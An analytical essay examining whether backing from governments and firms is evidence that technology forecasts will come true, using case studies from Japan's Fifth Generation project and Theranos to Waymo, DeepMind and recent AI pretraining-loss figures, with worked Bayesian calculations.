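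Other governments reacted quickly. In 1983 the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, a five-year plan to spend about $600 million. Britain's Alvey Programme began the same year with £350 million for five years. The European Community followed in 1984 with ESPRIT, which had about 1.5 billion ecus (a forerunner of the euro), half of it from industry. Each programme planned to spend more per year than Japan did.

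Little of the alarm can have come from a technical review of Japan's results, because Japan had no results yet. The Japanese institute opened in April 1982, and the committee that proposed the Alvey Programme reported that autumn. Its members could judge whether British computing needed more research, but nobody could yet test whether the Japanese machines would work.

Many people thought it risky to dismiss Japan's Fifth Generation computer project because the ministry behind it had helped Japanese companies catch up with American ones in memory chips. But catching up on an existing product is very different from inventing a machine that reasons. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading American AI researcher, spread the alarm in *The Fifth Generation* (1983), written with Pamela McCorduck. Feigenbaum understood the technology well, but he had also co-founded companies that sold knowledge-based software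 and stood to gain if the United States responded.

The foreign programmes also had other motives. *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, describes how DARPA's leaders already wanted a large computing programme and used the Japanese threat to sell it to Congress. European officials had been discussing joint research with electronics companies before the Japanese project started. It would have been wrong in 1984 to count four governments as believers in Japan's approach, because only Japan had built its programme around logic programming.

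The Japanese engineers did build their machines. The IPSJ Computer Museum, run by Japan's main computing society, lists five models, one with 512 processors, and calls the system the fastest of its kind in the world. But few customers wanted a specialized logic computer when ordinary computers were getting faster and cheaper every year. In June 1992 the New York Times reported that the effort was "fizzling to a close". Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led it, said critics were now attacking the project "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals".

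Some defenders thought the critics had misunderstood the project's goals. In *Japan's technology policy*, Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) argued that it was meant as basic research for the whole world's benefit, not as a way to make Japanese industry more competitive. That is hard to reconcile with the goals Shapiro recalled, which included systems for the major computer applications of the next decade. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven considered the plan itself the most valuable part, because it gathered experts' knowledge, built a consensus about the future and passed it on to Japanese industry.

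The project's backers were roughly right that people would eventually talk to computers in ordinary language and ask them to carry out tasks, but they were wrong about when and how this would happen. People now do this with neural networks trained on huge amounts of text.

### Psychic spying

In the early 1970s, American intelligence agencies began funding research into remote viewing, the supposed ability to see distant places or hidden objects by psychic means. They did so partly because they feared the Soviet Union would develop psychic spies first. The CIA paid for the first experiments, at the Stanford Research Institute in California, and military agencies later took over. The research cost about $20 million in total.

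An agency could fund research on remote viewing without believing in it, just as Google could with cold fusion. Google published its results after four years, but the psychic research continued for more than two decades, mostly in secret.

The $20 million spent over that period comes to less than $1 million a year. An agency that had found a reliable way to see inside Soviet bases would surely have spent far more, so the small budget is some evidence against remote viewing, though believers could argue that no agency would fund a programme for so long without getting results. Opinion within the government was also divided. In 1988 a National Research Council committee, working at the Army's request, found no scientific justification in 130 years of research for believing in psychic phenomena, but the programme continued for another seven years.

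In 1995 Congress had the CIA arrange an outside review. The CIA's *Statement of Work* (1995) asked the American Institutes for Research, a nonprofit, to assemble a "blue ribbon panel" and find out whether the programme met its objectives. The main reviewers were Jessica Utts, a statistician who found the evidence convincing, and Ray Hyman, a psychologist who did not.

In *An Assessment of the Evidence for Psychic Functioning*, Utts covered 770 sessions at the Stanford institute, with an average effect size of 0.209, and 445 later sessions elsewhere, with an average of 0.230. If a viewer describes a hidden picture and a judge ranks five pictures by how well they fit the description, guessing would put the right picture third on average. An effect size of 0.209 moves its average rank to about 2.7. Over 770 sessions, that difference is very unlikely to be luck, but it is too small to be of much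 use for spying.

Hyman accepted that chance didn't explain the results, but thought that flaws in the experiments might. In the final report, *An Evaluation of Remote Viewing*, Mumford, Rose and Goslin (1995) accepted that the laboratory effect was statistically significant. They couldn't tell whether its cause was psychic, partly because the experimenters had reused the same viewers, pictures and judge. They also found no case in which remote viewing had guided an intelligence operation, and the government closed the programme.

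Believers still cited the government's interest afterwards. Puthoff, the physicist who had started the research at Stanford, wrote of the government's "recent admission" that it had funded such work for more than two decades. A website about psychic research now presents Utts's assessment as the programme's official statistical evaluation and adds that "even the assigned skeptic agreed the statistics were solid." That description of Hyman's view is accurate but incomplete. The CIA commissioned assessments from both Utts and Hyman, so calling Utts's official makes one reviewer's opinion sound like the government's.

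Two decades of funding show that some officials thought remote viewing was worth a small gamble, or at least not worth stopping. The experiments are better evidence than the funding, because anyone can examine how they were done. Utts saw little point in running more experiments just to prove the effect, since people who rejected the existing data would reject new data too. But better-designed experiments, with new judges and pictures, could have changed a reasonable sceptic's mind.

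### Two meanings of nanotechnology

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described "molecular assemblers", tiny machines that would build things by guiding molecules into place one reaction at a time. They would be able to make almost any object cheaply, including copies of themselves. Drexler popularised the word "nanotechnology" for this idea.

The US government adopted the word "nanotechnology" with a wider meaning. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, with a budget of about $500 million for its first year, and a December 2003 law authorised $3.7 billion over four years. The Initiative covered nearly any work that used the special properties of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres across, including work on coatings, catalysts, computer chips and particles that carry drugs. Little of the money went to molecular assemblers.

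Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry and one of the Initiative's best-known supporters, thought assemblers were impossible. He debated Drexler in a trade magazine for chemists, whose editor introduced them as two of nanotechnology's biggest advocates (Baum, 2003, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*).

Smalley called his two objections fat fingers and sticky fingers. To control a chemical reaction, he argued, a machine would have to control many atoms around the place where it happens. The machine's fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too big to fit, and the atoms they held would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He argued that something like an assembler must be possible because living cells already contain ribosomes, molecular machines that build proteins by joining smaller molecules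 in a set order. Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, which would rule out making many useful materials, such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said his machines would not need water.

Ribosomes show that molecular machines can build complicated things precisely. But much of the promise of Drexler's claim came from the idea that a machine could build nearly anything, and ribosomes are not evidence for that. In 2006 a National Research Council committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such systems would eventually achieve.

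In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Wired* that technologies like assemblers could be extremely dangerous. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, claimed that Smalley attacked assemblers because such fears threatened the government's funding. Smalley may have had that motive, but Drexler's institute is a poor source on it, and the motive doesn't affect whether the argument about fat fingers is sound.

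The New Atlantis, an American journal about technology and society, argued in 2004 that politicians had Drexler's vision in mind when they voted for the money, rather than products such as stain-resistant trousers. The journal was sympathetic to Drexler, and it is hard to know what hundreds of lawmakers were thinking. If the journal was right, the agencies funded a different technology from the one politicians meant to support.

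Either way, outsiders could learn almost nothing about assemblers from the size of the budget. The agencies had good reasons to fund better catalysts and chips even if Smalley was right. A government that funds AI to read hospital scans likewise takes no position on superintelligence, although newspapers may call both "AI".

Ray Kurzweil (2003) sided with Drexler in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicting that by the 2020s molecular assembly would help people fight poverty, overcome disease and live longer. By late 2026 nobody had built a general-purpose assembler. The vision is overdue but not refuted, because nobody has proved that such an assembler is impossible.

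### What Walgreens knew about Theranos

Theranos, a start-up founded by Elizabeth Holmes, said its machine could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Walgreens, America's largest pharmacy chain, backed the technology and could have tested it. Investors put more than $700 million into Theranos, and in 2014 they valued it at $9 billion.

Theranos also had a famous board of directors, including two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, and a former defence secretary, William Perry. There were a few doctors, but most members knew much more about government than about blood tests, so their support was better evidence that Holmes could impress eminent people than that her technology worked. Their support also wasn't independent, because Shultz joined first and introduced Holmes to several of the others.

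The partnership with Walgreens looked like better evidence, because a pharmacy chain has to care whether its customers' test results are right. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Where the Walgreens-Theranos partnership went wrong*, it began when a Walgreens vice president met Holmes at a conference in 2010. Walgreens hired scientists at Johns Hopkins University to help evaluate the technology. California Healthline's *Beginning Days Of Walgreens-Theranos Partnership In The Spotlight*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, recounts that they told Holmes they needed the machine in their own laboratory. Theranos never delivered it. Fortune (2016) reported that Theranos did give Walgreens a device, but that the tests supplied with it were hard to compare with ordinary ones. Some Walgreens executives and advisers had doubts.

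Walgreens went ahead with its Theranos partnership anyway and put in at least $50 million. John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed Theranos, reports in *Bad Blood* (2018) that a Walgreens executive feared CVS, a rival chain, would sign a deal instead and the technology would turn out to work. If so, Walgreens could have wanted the partnership even if it thought the technology probably didn't work.

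Suppose an investor gives the machine a 20% chance of working and then hears that Walgreens has signed. If Walgreens had tested the machine properly, it might have signed 90% of the time if the machine worked and 10% of the time if it didn't. The likelihood ratio would be 9, which would raise the investor's credence to 69%. If Walgreens signed mainly because it feared competition from CVS, the figures might be 90% and 75%, and the credence should rise only to 23%. An investor who wrongly assumed that Walgreens had tested the machine properly would be far too confident.

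Fortune reported that Theranos had been looking for a respected pharmacy partner to boost its brand. At her trial, Holmes admitted that she had added the logos of two drug companies, Pfizer and Schering-Plough, to favourable reports that went to Walgreens and to investors. Neither drug company had agreed to this, so some of Theranos's endorsements were false.

By 2015 Theranos was testing blood at 41 Walgreens sites, nearly all of them in Arizona. The Wall Street Journal then revealed that Theranos was running most of its tests on other companies' machines. Walgreens ended the partnership in June 2016 and later sued. According to Drug Store News, Walgreens said in its complaint that Theranos had cancelled test results for 31,000 Walgreens customers, or 11.3% of those tested. Theranos answered that Walgreens had "consistently failed to meet its commitments". In 2022 a jury convicted Theranos's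 founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors, and a judge sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison.

### Meta's metaverse

Facebook's mistake seems to have been sincere. In October 2021 it changed its name to Meta, after the metaverse, a network of virtual worlds that people would enter with headsets. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Founder's Letter, 2021* (2021) that he hoped the metaverse would "reach a billion people" within a decade and host hundreds of billions of dollars of commerce. Fortune (2021) noted that he gave investors no date by which the metaverse would make a profit.

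The division that develops headsets and virtual worlds, Reality Labs, had already lost $6.6 billion in 2020. Its later operating losses, from the accounts of Meta (2026) and earlier years and, for the latest quarter, from Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026), were:

| Period | Operating loss |
| --- | --- |
| 2021 | $10.2 billion |
| 2022 | $13.7 billion |
| 2023 | $16.1 billion |
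| 2024 | $17.7 billion |
| 2025 | $19.2 billion |
| January to September 2026 | $12.8 billion |
| Total | $89.7 billion |

Reality Labs also makes smart glasses, whose sales are growing, so not all of this money went to the metaverse. But the metaverse's audience never came close to a billion. Horizon Worlds, Meta's main virtual world, rarely had more than a few hundred thousand users a month.

In January 2026 Meta cut about 1,500 jobs at Reality Labs and closed three game studios, according to Outlook Respawn. UploadVR's *Meta "Explicitly Separating" Horizon Worlds From Quest* quotes Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, as saying that virtual reality was "growing less quickly than we hoped". In March Meta told users that Horizon Worlds would stop working on its headsets, then reversed the decision about a day later when fans complained, Euronews (2026) reported. By October Zuckerberg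 was telling investors that Meta would slow its investment in virtual reality and prioritize "personal superintelligence". Meta expected Reality Labs to lose about $15 billion more in 2027.

Zuckerberg's decade runs until 2031, so the forecast has not formally failed, but only an extraordinary change could make it come true now.

Zuckerberg probably believed the forecast, though the losses alone don't prove it. If owning the successor to the smartphone were worth $1 trillion to Meta, spending $90 billion would make sense at any chance of success above 9%. But a firm that considered the metaverse a long shot would have had little reason to rename itself after it. Zuckerberg also kept spending while Meta's shares lost about three quarters of their value between September 2021 and November 2022.

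The spending is weaker evidence of what anyone besides Zuckerberg believed, because he controls most of Meta's votes. Shareholders who disagreed could sell their shares but couldn't stop him. Meta had sold millions of headsets and knew that business as well as anyone. That experience could help Meta build a better headset, but it couldn't show whether a billion people would want to wear one.

Other companies took Meta's commitment seriously and made plans of their own. In June 2022 the consultancy McKinsey estimated that the metaverse could be worth up to $5 trillion by 2030. It also counted more than $120 billion of investment in the first five months of that year, but over half of this was Microsoft's plan to buy Activision Blizzard for $69 billion. Microsoft mentioned the metaverse when it announced the deal, but the price was mostly evidence of demand for Activision's video games. Games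 such as *Call of Duty* and *Candy Crush* were valuable with or without a metaverse.

Meta is now spending even more on AI under the same chief executive. His mistake about headsets is a small reason to discount his forecasts about superintelligence. It doesn't show that AI will also disappoint, since AI already has over a billion users and the metaverse never had many.

### Why famous failures give no failure rate

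People began citing these backers' support before any of the backers had seen the promised technology work. Walgreens could have insisted on a test, but nobody could test a molecular assembler or a metaverse with a billion users, because neither existed. When an institution backs a long-range vision, outsiders should therefore ask which part of the vision the institution could check.

Fear of a rival was also common. Western governments feared Japan, American intelligence agencies feared the Soviet Union, and Walgreens feared CVS. Zuckerberg wanted a platform that Apple and Google didn't control. Backing motivated by such fears is weaker evidence that a vision will succeed, and the same is true of spending on AI.

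We can't tell from these cases how often institutional backing goes wrong, because this section includes only failures. Suppose that governments and large firms have prominently backed 200 technological visions since 1980. We could easily find five famous failures whether 10 of them failed or 190 did, so finding five gives us almost no evidence about which is true. The famous failures also aren't typical, since people remember Theranos for the fraud and the metaverse for the size of the losses. Most failed projects probably ended with a small budget cut and no newspaper story.

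The features these failures share may not be warning signs either. Even if fear of a rival lay behind 80% of failed projects, that fear would help predict failure only if it were less common among successful projects. Fear of the Soviet Union also led the United States to fund the Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon.

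## When was institutional backing right, and did it help make the claim true?

When President Kennedy proposed in May 1961 that Americans should land on the Moon within the decade, the United States had sent one person into space, for 15 minutes. Congress then paid for the Apollo programme, and without that money nobody would have landed in 1969. An institution that backs a claim about the future may know the claim is already likely to come true, and may also make it likelier by paying for the work.

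### Information and money

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain kind of machine is physically possible. If it is, engineers have a 10% chance of building one by 2040 without a large backer and a 40% chance with one. Without the backer, the chance that the machine will exist by 2040 is 50% × 10%, or 5%.

A billionaire then picks this project by drawing its name from a hat. The draw is not evidence about whether the machine is possible, so that chance is still 50%. But the chance that it will exist by 2040 has risen to 50% × 40%, or 20%. The reader should therefore become more confident in the forecast, even though the backer had no special knowledge.

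We can replace the billionaire with a firm that has studied the design and would back a possible machine 80% of the time and an impossible one 40% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 2. Its backing raises the chance that the machine is possible to 67%, and the chance that it will exist by 2040 to 27%. If the firm had published an equally reliable favourable opinion without funding the machine, the chance of it existing by 2040 would have risen only to about 7%.

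In each case

P(built) = P(possible) × P(built | possible)

The chance that a technology gets built is the chance that it is possible multiplied by the chance that it gets built if it is possible. Information changes the reader's estimate of the first number, and money raises the second. Money can't help if the technology is impossible, like a perpetual-motion machine. The product also can't be larger than the first number, so a reader who gives cold fusion a 1% chance of being real should never give a cold fusion power station more than a 1% chance of being built, however much Google spends, unless the spending turns up new evidence.

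A hire that doesn't affect the outcome can't be better evidence for a forecast than the beliefs of the leaders who made the hire. That limit doesn't apply when the backing pays for the work, because the billionaire had no belief about the machine. The effect of the money depends on what would have happened without it. If another backer would have paid the same amount, the reader's forecast should already have allowed for that funding.

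### ARPA's money and Licklider's forecast

In 1961 the Kennedy administration wanted better computer systems for commanding military forces, and ARPA, the Pentagon research agency later called DARPA, commissioned a study. *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003) notes that the study's report never mentioned time-sharing, in which several people use one computer at once. ARPA then set up a computing office, and ARPA's director, Jack Ruina, hired the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider to run it. History of Information's *Licklider at the Information Processing Techniques Office, Begins Funding Research* dates the appointment to 1 October 1962 and puts the initial budget at $10 million a year.

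Licklider had already written in 1960 that it seemed reasonable to expect, in 10 or 15 years, a "thinking center" that would combine a library with computers that helped people think. Telephone lines would connect it to its users, and faster lines would join such centres in a network. At ARPA he spent the money on pursuing this idea. Eight of the first nine organisations his office funded in 1963 worked on time-sharing, and in a memo that April he addressed them as members of the "Intergalactic Computer Network". The office later paid for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which began linking computers in 1969, about when Licklider had predicted.

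He had seen small versions of most of the parts before he joined ARPA. The air defence system SAGE already linked computers across the country. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he had tried an experimental computer operated through a screen. His employer, Bolt, Beranek and Newman, had a time-sharing system that served two users at first and later five.

ARPA's choice of Licklider is weak evidence that the agency foresaw any of this, because it had asked for help with military command. Licklider then used its money to pursue his own forecast. It would have been wrong to report in 1962 that the Pentagon believed in thinking centres, but hearing about the $10 million a year was a good reason to become more confident that such centres would exist.

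The same office also funded AI work at four of the nine organisations. In 1958 Licklider estimated that it would take 10 to 20 years before machines could do much thinking of military value by themselves, though in 1960 he allowed that it might take 500. They still could not do so after 20 years. Engineers could build networked computing by enlarging and connecting parts that already worked, but in 1963 nobody had a small thinking machine to build on.

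Licklider's support could also slow people down. Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, wanted a workstation with its own computer at his laboratory in northern California. Licklider instead made him connect a display to a time-shared machine hundreds of miles away in Santa Monica. Engelbart recalled that the first year was "very unproductive".

### What Google saw in DeepMind

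Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. DeepMind's founders wanted to build AGI, which few researchers then considered a serious goal. Co-founder Shane Legg gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. According to TIME, most AI researchers dismissed this, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both changed their minds in 2023.

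Google had reason to buy DeepMind whether or not it accepted Legg's date for AGI. A month before the sale, DeepMind's researchers had published a program that learned to play seven Atari games from the screen's pixels and the score. It used the same method for every game and beat an expert human player at three of them. Google could find many uses for software that learns like this in its advertising business and data centres.

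Google's purchase then helped DeepMind succeed. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) draws on a biography by Sebastian Mallaby, which says Demis Hassabis knew when he sold the laboratory that the race would depend on who could afford to keep going. In 2019 alone, DeepMind lost £477 million and Google's group wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it, which few independent laboratories could have survived. By then DeepMind's software had beaten one of the world's best Go players, and its later program for predicting the shapes of proteins won Hassabis a share of a Nobel prize.

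Google was therefore right about the laboratory's ability. That success is only modest evidence for Legg's forecast, because a system can predict the shape of a protein without being able to do most other intellectual work.

Legg's forecast also wasn't independent of Kurzweil's, so Google didn't gain two separate forecasts for the end of the 2020s by hiring Ray Kurzweil in 2012 and buying DeepMind in 2014. Legg told TIME that he first made his forecast after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and he took it seriously enough to go back to university in 2003 for a doctorate in AI. By sending a capable engineer into the field, Kurzweil's book may have made its own prediction slightly more likely to come true.

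### Langley's aircraft and the Wright brothers'

The US War Department was right to back the claim about flight, but it chose the wrong aircraft. In May 1896 Samuel Langley, the astronomer who headed the Smithsonian Institution, launched a steam-powered model over the Potomac River. It weighed 25 pounds and flew about 3,300 feet with nobody aboard, according to Air & Space Magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History*. Theodore Roosevelt, then assistant secretary of the Navy, recommended in 1898 that the government find out whether the machine would work on a scale useful in war. The War Department gave Langley $50,000.

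Paying for the test was reasonable, because the model had flown. But Langley built his full-size aircraft mainly by enlarging the model. Multiplying every dimension of an aircraft by four multiplies its wing area by 16 and its weight by 64, so each square foot of wing has to carry four times the load. Langley's wings were too weak, and his design would have given the pilot little control even if they had held. The aircraft fell into the river on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December.

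Nine days later the Wright brothers flew at Kitty Hawk. Orville later recalled that inventing the aeroplane had cost about $1,000, according to the National Park Service's *Wilbur and Orville*. The Army's final report on Langley's project, quoted in *Rebuilding a Reputation*, concluded that a practical machine "on these lines" would still take years of work by experts, which may have been true of Langley's design.

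The Army then rejected the Wrights in January 1905 with a form letter saying that their machine apparently had not reached "the stage of practical operation". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The First Military Airplane* links the Army's attitude to the $50,000 it had lost on Langley and to questions from Congress. The National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have* says that until late 1906 the government treated the brothers' offers as requests for research money. By then they had flown as far as 24 miles and were offering a contract under which the buyer would pay nothing if the machine failed.

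The Army would probably have sent the same letter whether or not the Wrights could fly, so the letter was almost no evidence against them. Henry Weaver, who made cash carriers for department stores, learned far more in December 1905, when he spent a day in Dayton and asked the farmers next to the Wrights' field what they had seen.

Langley may still have helped people to fly. Peter Jakab, a curator at the Smithsonian, told Air & Space Magazine that few people took flight seriously in the 1890s and that Langley's interest gave the field credibility. Wilbur Wright later wrote that Langley's belief in human flight helped lead the brothers to begin. If so, Langley's prestige helped aviation more than the War Department's money did.

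### Driverless cars

In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle was the fastest to finish a desert course of about 140 miles. The best one covered about seven miles. A year later five vehicles finished a similar course. When Google hired some of the leading engineers from these contests and started its own project in 2009, it already had good evidence that cars could drive themselves, at least where there were no pedestrians.

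Backers then gave dates that were far too early. In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. Ford promised in 2016 to have cars without steering wheels carrying passengers by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, didn't open driverless rides to the general public until October 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune.

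Waymo needed Google's money because it earned very little for its first decade. But money was not enough on its own. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in 2024 after spending more than $10 billion.

Some of the delay occurred because serious accidents are rare. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash for every 100 million miles. If driverless cars were as dangerous, they would have a 5% chance of driving 300 million miles without one, so a company needs about that many miles without a fatal crash to be reasonably confident that its cars are safer. A hundred cars that each drive 100,000 miles a year would take 30 years, and 3,000 cars would take one. A rich company can buy 3,000 cars, but it can't responsibly send them out without drivers until they are already fairly safe, and its engineers need time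 to find and fix the cars' mistakes in unusual situations.

In 2012, Google's spending was a good reason to expect driverless cars eventually, but Brin's confidence was weak evidence that they would arrive by 2017.

### The long neglect of neural networks

A neural network learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections between many simple units. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book that proved limits on what networks with one layer of adjustable connections could do. Their best-known kind of example is easy to check. Suppose a unit multiplies two inputs, each 0 or 1, by weights w₁ and w₂ and switches on if the total is greater than a threshold t. It is supposed to switch on when exactly one input is 1. That requires

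- w₁ > t and w₂ > t, so that either input alone switches it on;
- t ≥ 0, so that it stays off when both inputs are 0;
- w₁ + w₂ ≤ t, so that it stays off when both inputs are 1.

But if both weights are greater than t, their sum is greater than 2t, which is at least t. The requirements contradict each other, so no weights work.

An extra layer solves the problem. One unit can detect that at least one input is 1, another can detect that both are, and a final unit can subtract the second result from the first. Minsky and Papert's proof was correct, and they knew that larger networks could do more. But they suspected, without proof, that studying those networks would lead nowhere. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called backpropagation could train networks with extra layers to do useful things.

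The other famous critique dealt even less with neural networks. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had not had the impact its researchers had promised, and British support for the field fell sharply. Lighthill was writing about AI as a whole, and he was most critical of attempts to build general-purpose robots and more favorable to computer models of the brain.

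Funders and critics also weren't independent of each other. In 1963 Licklider's office, the largest American funder of computing, paid for AI research by Minsky's group, among others. Minsky was a leading sceptic about neural networks, and Kita notes that he counted Licklider among his mentors.

*Idealists, Big Tech, and AI* (Hackford, 2021) describes Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* as being about the scientists who kept working on neural networks in obscurity. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding a small programme, led by Hinton, that brought together Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and others who still believed in the approach. In 2012 Hinton and two students entered a network in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. It made errors on about 15% of the images, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Google soon bought their start-up.

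The winning network had learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two powerful graphics chips. Nobody could have run that test in 1973, so neural networks would have looked disappointing to funders whether or not they would eventually work. Suppose funders had an 85% chance of neglecting the idea if it would eventually succeed and 95% if it never would. Their neglect then has a likelihood ratio of 0.89, which lowers a 20% credence to about 18%.

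Neglect of neural networks also helped produce the weak results that seemed to justify it. With little money, researchers had fewer students and slower computers, so they had less to show the next funder. A reader who counted both the lack of money and the lack of results as evidence against neural networks would have partly counted the same thing twice.

Neglect isn't a good sign either. Institutions ignore thousands of ideas, most of which deserve it, and people remember this one because it worked.

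### Moore's law as a timetable

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised this to every two years. Sarma and colleagues describe how the American semiconductor industry used the observation, known as Moore's law, as the baseline for published roadmaps in the 1990s, so that companies and governments could coordinate their research and investment. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't match that pace.

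A shared timetable matters in this industry because a new chip needs new printing machines, materials and design software at the same time. Suppose a company that makes the printing machines will gain $3 billion from having its next model ready in two years if the other suppliers are ready too, and lose $2 billion if they aren't. If p is the chance that the others will be ready, it should go ahead when

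3p − 2(1 − p) > 0

which means when p is above 40%. If every supplier thinks the chance is 30%, none of them invests and the new chip doesn't appear. If a roadmap persuades them all that it is 60%, they all invest and the chip arrives on time. The physics is the same in both cases.

The roadmap could not overcome physical limits. Chip makers had also expected processor speeds to keep rising, but around 2005 speeds levelled off at a few gigahertz because faster chips became too hot. Manufacturers kept fitting more components onto each chip and used them to do more things at once.

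### Forecasts that change AI's future

Sarma and colleagues think AI forecasts have a similar effect. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and may speed AI up, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. Forecasts can also have effects the forecaster doesn't want, such as when an alarming one prompts regulation. Forecasters and AI firms share friends and incentives, so they may all push expectations in the same wrong direction.

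A forecast can help bring about what it predicts and still be too optimistic. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of arriving by 2035 if nobody believes in it, and every percentage point of public confidence adds half a point by attracting money. If people become 60% confident, the real chance rises to 40% (10% + 30%). Their confidence has made the technology four times as likely to arrive by then, but 60% is still 20 points too high. Only a forecast of 20% would be accurate once everyone believed it, since that belief would raise the chance to 20% (10% + 10%).

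Saffron Huang objects to AI forecasts for this sort of reason in *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, her response in Reboot to Daniel Kokotajlo's *AI 2027*. She calls attempts to predict AI outcomes accurately "highly counterproductive for good outcomes" and thinks the authors' emphasis on their credentials misleads people new to the subject. A detailed story about a race to superintelligence could indeed persuade companies and governments to start racing.

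Institutional backing could also persuade people to prevent the predicted outcome. Suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI disaster at 10%, and then a well-informed government pays for research to avert one. If that decision has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the reader should raise the estimate to 14%. But if the research will cut that risk by a third, the final estimate is 9.5%, so the reader should end up slightly less worried even though the government's backing was evidence of danger.

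### Which AI forecasts can money bring about?

Money can most directly fulfill forecasts of how much computing AI firms will have. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing and investment as much more robust signals than specific dates for AGI. More computing has also produced better models for years, so money probably makes many forecasts of model capabilities more likely to come true. It could even bring about AGI as OpenAI and Microsoft once defined it, a system able to generate $100 billion in profit.

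An additional backer now makes less difference than it once did. In 2014 Google's money greatly changed what DeepMind could attempt. In 2026, when four firms alone plan to spend more than $700 billion, another $1 billion adds about 0.14%. If a forecast already assumes the $700 billion, the announcement of a data centre that was part of the plan is no reason to raise the forecast.

Money does less to make a forecast come true when the results take years to observe. An AI system might propose a drug against ageing in an afternoon, but doctors would need many years to find out whether people who took it lived longer. A company can pay for a larger trial, and perhaps for better early measurements, but it can't get ten-year results in two years. Forecasts about courts and hospitals also depend on whether judges, doctors and patients accept the technology, which a firm can influence but not control.

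Some claims are true or false regardless of funding. If Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind is right that a computer program can never have experiences, a larger budget won't produce one that does. If he is wrong, money might help someone build a conscious system, but such a system would have been possible anyway.

Henry Shevlin's prediction is only about how many researchers will take AI consciousness seriously, so money could help it come true. AI firms could pay for conferences, research posts and jobs like Shevlin's own, and this might make the prediction come true even if no AI system ever felt anything.

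## Do AI firms know more than outsiders, and have their forecasts been better?

People who work at AI firms can use models that nobody outside has seen, which is a good reason to listen to them about what the next models will do. It is harder to tell whether their forecasts have been better than other people's, because many of the best-known forecasts came from people who expected fast progress, and progress has been fast.

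### What insiders see first

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they contained 372 families of results. A month earlier, the same model had produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An outsider who read that proof in September could not tell whether the model was good at mathematics in general or had been lucky once. OpenAI's researchers had access to the model, so they could find out by giving it about 4,000 problems. It produced roughly one family of results for every 11 problems, and nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt.

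Mathematicians who advise OpenAI asked AI firms to stop testing hard problems on private models, because such testing risked "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field".

Firms also see how well training is going. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Researchers then test it on text it hasn't seen. If the model gives the correct tokens probabilities p₁ to p_N, its loss is

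L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower numbers are better. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but AI firms rarely share the figures.

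OpenAI's staff could watch the company's pretraining loss fall faster for months before outsiders saw the figures, which OpenAI published in November 2026. The figures covered 13 models, tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. This is equivalent to perplexity falling by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

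Outsiders may not have missed much. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argued that public information already explained most of the jump. OpenAI was widely known to have struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and in about March its president, Greg Brockman, had described a new model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, a careful outsider could have expected a sudden improvement without seeing any private data.

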